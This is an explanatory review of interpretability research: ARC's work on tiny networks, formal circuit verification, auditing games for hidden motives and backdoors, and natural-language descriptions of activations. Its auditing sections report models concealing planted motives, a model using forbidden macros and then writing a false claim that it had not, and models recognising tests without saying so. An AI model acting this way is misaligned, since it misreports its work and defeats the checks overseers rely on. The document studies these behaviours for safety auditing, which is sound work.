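The experiments include ReLU networks, which the theorems don't cover. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events to be estimated became rarer. The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and Wu and colleagues can only conjecture how fast.

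Random weights are a favourable case because they contain no learned structure that could make neurons depend on one another in unexpected ways. *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. In that network, the low-order cumulants may not be the largest, so cumulant propagation isn't expected to work.

### Counting surprise in a ten-parameter network

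ARC uses a stricter test, surprise accounting, to decide whether it fully understands a model. Without an explanation, someone might expect a network that chooses between two answers to be right half the time. A thousand right answers in a row would then carry 1,000 bits of surprise, as much as a thousand coin flips that all land heads. A good explanation makes the accuracy unsurprising without relying on too many coincidences of its own.

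*AlgZoo* analyzes a recurrent network with two hidden neurons and ten parameters. The network takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. Its output depends on the sign of a·x − b·y, where the positive coefficients a and b take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. In the other two, a and b are equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2^11).

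If a and b were exactly equal there, the network would never be wrong. Their small difference tilts the boundary between its two answers away from the line x = y by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The two slivers between the boundary and the line total 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, so the estimated error rate is about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, which would take tens of thousands of samples to establish.

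The explanation relies on these checks:

| What the explanation checks | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2^11 in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC calls a model fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. Nobody has measured that number for this network, though ARC judges 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. The test is therefore less exact than the arithmetic suggests. It still rules out explanations that merely list cases, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the number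 of bits needed to store the weights.

### How far AlgZoo has got

The models in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Three of them do the second-largest task with lists of different lengths:

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | fully understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

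For the 32-parameter model, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. The 432-parameter model has too many cases for this, so they looked for features instead.

Two of its 16 hidden neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. After the inputs 3 and 7, one neuron holds approximately 3, the previous maximum, and the other holds 4, the amount by which 7 exceeds it. Another neuron calculates roughly how far the latest input falls short of the maximum. Two more make the same comparison with the maximum that would remain if one recent input were left out. These maximums are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. For the list 3, 7, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 7, 5 and 7.

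ARC used the idea to hand-build a network that is 99 per cent accurate, though it has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections that the researchers couldn't explain. The approximations also introduce errors, which are larger for the more complex neurons. The researchers couldn't account for those errors, so they couldn't show by calculation why the model is right 95.3 per cent of the time rather than 80 or 99.

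In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader found a formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, that accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variation in four neurons' activations, or about 95 per cent on some subsets. Another described how the final activations encode the position of the second-largest number. Someone then asked whether this description could be turned into an estimate of the model's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights rather than only observed. Someone replied that the list of active neurons follows a stable pattern after a large input. Once that pattern is known, the remaining calculation is linear and much easier to analyse. The reply included code for this analysis, but not an estimate that matched sampling.

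The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own published progress since January has mainly been the result on random networks. In its 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe learned structure to an estimator, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

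### Circuits with provable guarantees

Other researchers keep the guarantee but ask for less. They don't try to explain a network's accuracy on all inputs, only to prove that a circuit agrees with the network near some chosen examples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two such properties:

- **Input robustness.** Everything outside the circuit stays fixed at constant values. For every input within a small distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's.
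- **Patching robustness.** The inputs are the chosen examples themselves. The circuit's output must stay within δ when the activations outside the circuit take any combination of values that the network could produce on inputs from a stated region.

To check either property, the method joins the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network. An existing verifier then tries to prove a limit on how much their outputs differ. The search starts with the whole network and removes parts one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

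Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual approach of testing each removal on sampled inputs. The table gives results for input robustness on small image classifiers. All the circuits found with proofs were robust.

| Images | Robust circuits found by sampling | Average circuit size, sampling / proof | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
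| MNIST handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found stopped matching the network on some inputs close to the examples. Adding about one to three parts fixed this. The standard forms of ablation, which set activations outside the circuit to zero or to their averages, also often produced fragile circuits, and only 33 to 63 per cent passed the test of patching robustness.

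A circuit can be proven faithful without being the only faithful one. In one toy example, six parts compute y, x, x, x XOR y, x XOR y and 0, and the network combines them all with XOR, which always gives y. The first three parts form a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, yet the first part is enough by itself. The second and fourth parts also compute y together, though neither does so alone. A search that removes parts one at a time might stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary or that uses a different method.

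Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids the first problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The search then finds a circuit from which no set of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful, although a different circuit may be smaller. They also prove that this condition holds if the circuit has to pass both robustness tests, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of possible activations is itself possible. The last assumption is strong, and the XOR network violates it because h1 can be 0 and h2 can be 1, but never at the same time. A test could also allow impossible mixtures, but it would then be stricter than the network's real behaviour requires.

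The method also depends on verifiers that can't yet handle the largest models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* takes a different approach to non-uniqueness. It gives conditions for two models to share an interpretation, based on how similar their internal representations are.

### What "The Misery" proves

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply formal verification to language models. They study how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can differ from the parts of a model they replace. Despite its title, the paper does not prove that interpretability is impossible.

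A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, their outputs differ by at most δ in each coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the output is compared with its own input. The main proposition assumes that the set is a box, with a separate range for each coordinate of the residual stream. If the algorithm verifies a bound δ, the bound holds for every point in the box. The algorithm may fail to verify a bound that does hold, because it overestimates the range of possible outputs.

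The running time grows in proportion to the number of features and the square of the residual stream's width. On a laptop, checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes. To build each box, Ladner and Althoff ran paraphrases of a sentence through the model and took the smallest box containing the resulting activations at one word.

They also searched each box for points that change the 20 strongest features as much as possible. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the average overlap at the worst layer was 0.27 with paraphrases that changed one word and 0.05 with ones that rewrote the sentence. For its transcoder, the figures were 0.70 and 0.38.

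These results are worrying for anyone who reads features to check a model, but they need careful interpretation. A box contains many combinations of coordinates that no paraphrase produced, so a bad point inside it may not correspond to any sentence. In the paper's main example, changing "someone" to "somebody" helps define the box, but the features for biology disappear at a point found by searching inside it. The underlying model also changed its predicted next token on 21 per cent of the one-word paraphrases, so some changes in the features may correctly reflect changes in the model.

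Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the certified difference at one layer of GPT-2 by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout a box. On very small boxes, the retrained version's certified difference was almost three times the original's.

Each guarantee also covers only one layer. To cover a whole model, every possible output of one layer would have to fall inside the box checked for the next. For GPT-2's sixth layer, the boxes are about five times too small. Even a perfectly faithful replacement could lack a feature for some dangerous behaviour, so an auditor who reads only its features might miss that behaviour.

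### Limits in the worst case

Ladner and Althoff note that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can settle every case. Typical cases aren't necessarily hard, though, and verifiers work within this limit by sometimes returning no answer.

Obfuscation poses a more direct problem for reading weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient method can tell which one a scrambled version came from. A truth table is a simple example. The table for XOR is the same whether its author was thinking of "the count of ones, minus twice AND" or "OR, but not AND". Obfuscation would do something similar for functions whose tables are far too long to write down.

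If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an auditor might be able to run the network but have no practical way to recover the original method. This worst-case limit doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles networks, and researchers have recovered programs from small trained networks that weren't scrambled. ARC takes the worst case seriously because training might favour weights that fool people. It proposes watching training and recording structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights couldn't do this.

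### Is the standard too strict?

ARC's standard can seem too demanding. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict new failures without estimating the model's loss. Estimating ordinary accuracy by sampling also takes little computation. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. What researchers know about the network's neurons can still be true and useful even if they can't match that estimate by calculation.

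ARC replies that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so a full explanation of a language model would have to include explanations of this kind. A partial explanation can also seem more complete than it is. For the 432-parameter network, researchers can describe several neurons, fit others with a simple formula and build a better network by hand, but they still can't calculate how often the original is right.

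The reply is convincing against claims of complete understanding, but less so for narrow questions. For example, the three-branch rule showed when the XOR network's output can be negative, although no one knew the average output.

An accurate estimate of the loss can also miss the rare behaviour that an auditor most wants to find. The trigger in the MD5 network is so rare that ignoring it would change an estimate of the average output by only about 3 × 10^-39. To find such a trigger, an auditor would have to estimate the probability of the rare output with an error much smaller than that probability. ARC ultimately wants such estimates for catastrophic behaviour, but the theorems so far cover only average outputs of networks with random weights.

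## What audits with recovered mechanisms have found

An auditor with a complete program recovered from a model could search it for a hidden trigger, trace an answer back to the lines that produced it, and prove that certain outputs never occur. Nobody has such a program for a language model, so auditors have worked with partial knowledge, such as the roles of some neurons, a list of learned features, or written descriptions of activations. How well this works depends on whether they want to find a planted flaw, explain a known behaviour, or show that a behaviour is absent.

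Audits for planted flaws are the easiest to test because researchers know the right answer. They train a trait into a model and check whether the auditor names it. To credit a tool with a success, they also need to know how often auditors succeed without it and, ideally, how often auditors report a flaw in models with no planted flaw.

Explaining an observed behaviour requires causal evidence. Changing the supposed cause should change the behaviour as the explanation predicts, preferably on new inputs. The long lists that made the bracket-counting circuit fail are evidence of this kind, as is the edit that turned emoticons into surprised faces.

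Showing that a behaviour is absent is much harder, because the argument must cover every input in a stated set, as the three-branch rule does for the XOR network. An unsuccessful search is evidence of absence only if there is good reason to think it would have found the behaviour if it were present.

### Searching for a planted trait

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a trait and hide it, then measure how much a tool helps an investigator find the trait. *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 56 language models for this game. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation or having a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, so differences in its success show how much each tool helps.

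The agent did best with black-box tools, which work only with a model's inputs and outputs, though tools that read internals sometimes helped. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Success also depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the trait. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing even harder.

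The success rate in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the researchers trained the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours would help as much with ones that arise naturally. One reason for doubt is that training a model on a narrow subject can leave conspicuous traces in its activations, which mostly disappear when the training data also include ordinary text.

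### Describing activations in English

Internal evidence did better in an auditing game reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first describes a vector from the residual stream in words. The second, which keeps only the model's earlier layers, estimates the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the finished NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

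This goal doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The game used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive, which Marks and colleagues had designed for an earlier study. The motive concerns reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented an Oxford University paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they recommend seeing a doctor. They trained the target model on documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

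The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to find the root cause of the target model's odd behavior, which is that the model has learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon and exploits them. The researchers varied the agent's tools and how much of the target's training data it could search.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
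|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could identify the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher win rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical successful audit without access to training data, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, including chocolate, but none for the general concept of reward-model bias. NLAs mainly helped agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

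Agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the fault came from later training and searched there. The agents with only the pretraining text found the Oxford documents almost at once. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who chose that layer might have missed the cause.

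Two features of the design may have favoured NLAs. The researchers changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which seems fair but makes the results hard to compare with previous ones. The network that writes the descriptions also began as a copy of the target, which had already trained on the Oxford documents, so it might mention reward models from its own memory rather than because the activation represents them. This matters little when an auditor only wants a lead to follow up, but it weakens claims about what the model was representing when it wrote a particular recipe.

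### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Shone and Dunlap used the model's own neurons, so they needed no second network. Researchers disagree about whether neurons are sound units for explaining a whole model, but an audit only needs some neurons to be informative. An auditor can read from the weights what a neuron adds, but needs activations to know when and how strongly it does so.

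Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and they built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. Working from the weights is closer to reading a program than using an NLA, which needs activations from chosen text. But the comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

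Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their outputs, used as steering vectors, changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An auditor with good labels is therefore probably better off training a classifier. Neurons are more useful when nobody has collected examples of the behaviour.

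Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through it and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which is the study's most useful result for auditors. A lower score on a cybersecurity test therefore may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Where unlearning generalised, it seemed to work through something like a backdoor. Auditors can refute a claim that a model lacks some knowledge by finding one surviving mechanism, even if they cannot explain the rest of the model.

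### Explaining behaviour before release

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt and long before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language.

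They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples. This is good evidence because the explanation led them to a fault they could confirm without trusting the NLA. A more direct test of the cause would be to retrain the model without those examples.

In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from the descriptions that the model had calculated 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported their conclusion that the model had relied on its earlier calculation. In the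 graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify causes of the model's behaviour. They told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random one. However, the original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

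In a more worrying example, Mythos Preview was told during training to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model wrote nothing about doing so.

The finding most relevant to a release decision is probably that Opus 4.6 can represent a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Good behaviour in a safety test is less reassuring if the model might behave differently elsewhere. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of conversations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned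 that it was being tested.

The descriptions often include false details, such as a historical figure whom the text never mentions. These errors can be found by checking the text. Because there is no such direct check for a claim about what the model believes, the researchers changed conditions that should affect whether it believes it is being tested. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction. The researchers conclude that the measure can be used to compare evaluations, but that a score of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 per cent of the time.

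These cases affected how Anthropic interpreted its tests and where it looked for faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods, not as a test that a model must pass before release.

### Looking for differences nobody specified

All these investigations began with a planted trait or a suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a less guided search that compares two models and lists the features that only one of them has. The method trains one network to describe the activations of both models, with a shared set of features and a separate set for each model. Without the separate sets, such networks tend to wrongly match a feature that only one model has to a feature in the other.

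A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. The feature appeared in all five runs of the method. A feature in Llama for American exceptionalism appeared in four of five runs. Amplifying it made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. These results show that the feature can produce such assertions, but not that Llama normally relies on it.

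One comparison can produce thousands of features, and perhaps only a small fraction of them matter, so someone still has to decide which ones to investigate. The method is also unlikely to flag a flaw that both models share. This is a serious limitation when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, because both may have learned the same flaw from similar data.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

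One search in the NLA study missed something known to be present. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA measure detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it. The statement takes up a small part of a response of several thousand tokens, of which the researchers read only 50. If awareness showed at 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 22 per cent of the time. Reading more tokens might not be enough, because the descriptions of tokens next to the statement did not express awareness either.

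Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a single 10,000-token response would also produce about 5 million tokens to read. Even then, the descriptions would leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. The researchers also worry that a model might have a backdoor whose trigger it cannot describe.

Charbel-Raphaël argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), and in a later review of that essay, that a complete list of features would not be enough for an audit either. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained only on text without a backdoor's trigger won't learn a feature for the hidden behaviour. A feature for lies would also be hard to interpret, because a model may know about lies, or be able to lie, without ever lying to a user.

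Removing a backdoor without finding it doesn't seem to work well either. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered each model along a direction built from six general questions, which Anthropic had previously used to detect models with hidden triggers. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The six questions might still be useful for detection, since this experiment was about removal.

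### Learning from models in chess and biology

The closest test so far of microscope AI, the proposal to learn from a model instead of deploying it, was in chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) looked in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that helped it play well but were new to people. They then taught these concepts to skilled players. According to a summary by Stephen Casper, quoted by Charbel-Raphaël, the players learned new ideas that were useful in their own play.

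The method combined AlphaZero's play with an analysis of its activations, and it recovered ideas that people can learn rather than a program. Charbel-Raphaël considers it closer to a detailed study of behaviour than to reverse engineering, and notes that AlphaZero acts, whereas a microscope model would only predict. Charbel-Raphaël also expects future general-purpose AI to teach such concepts directly. That would be easier, but people would need another way to check what they were told. Chess players can test ideas by playing, but this is harder to do in fields where results take years.

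Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports recovering a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute. Biologists had already worked out much of this tree, so the result is a check on the method rather than a discovery. It shows that the activations contain biological structure, but not how the model uses that structure to make predictions. Goodfire argues that scientific models are good for testing interpretability because researchers can compare their findings with the physical world. It hopes the same methods will eventually reveal unknown biological principles.

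### The dispute over pragmatic and ambitious research

Researchers disagree about whether to improve partial tools like these or to keep working towards a full account of a network. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, prefers those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress with experiments.

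Critics had long asked for such measurements. Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that other methods would probably serve any goal of interpretability better. The later review says sparse autoencoders worked better than expected, but still finds no mechanistic method that beats ordinary ones at a practical goal on a realistic task. The agent in *AuditBench* did best with black-box tools, which gives this view some support.

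The NLA results show that internal evidence can help an auditor who has no training data, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the network that writes the descriptions is itself a black box. It can't show which part of an activation led to a description or what algorithm the model carries out. A tool can therefore meet the pragmatic standard without recovering any mechanism.

Supporters of ambitious research reply that it is too early to judge the work by its usefulness on present models. In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's essay, Richard Ngo compares doing so to asking for applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and argues that designing safe AI requires understanding what happens inside it. ARC's attempts to account for every error of a tiny network have a similar rationale, as do the weight-sparse models of Leo Gao and colleagues, which are less efficient but have circuits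 that people can trace.

Goodfire is also optimistic, partly because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network, which biologists can't do with a living cell. In its essay, Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, so the field may have much easy progress left. Cammarata considers most neurons readable as they are, and thinks researchers can now use AI agents to study them through large-scale experiments. These are reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that a complete account of a large model is within reach.

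Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand networks fully, has since moved to the pragmatic side. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' outputs are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

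Lindsey's reasons also weaken Charbel-Raphaël's objection, because black-box tools may not remain as strong an alternative as models do more of their reasoning internally. The pragmatic approach seems better for now for finding flaws and explaining incidents, since developers need answers about models they already use. But better scores on known behaviours will not by themselves show that a model lacks some other behaviour. To make that claim, a developer still needs the ambitious research to succeed, or a proof of something much narrower.
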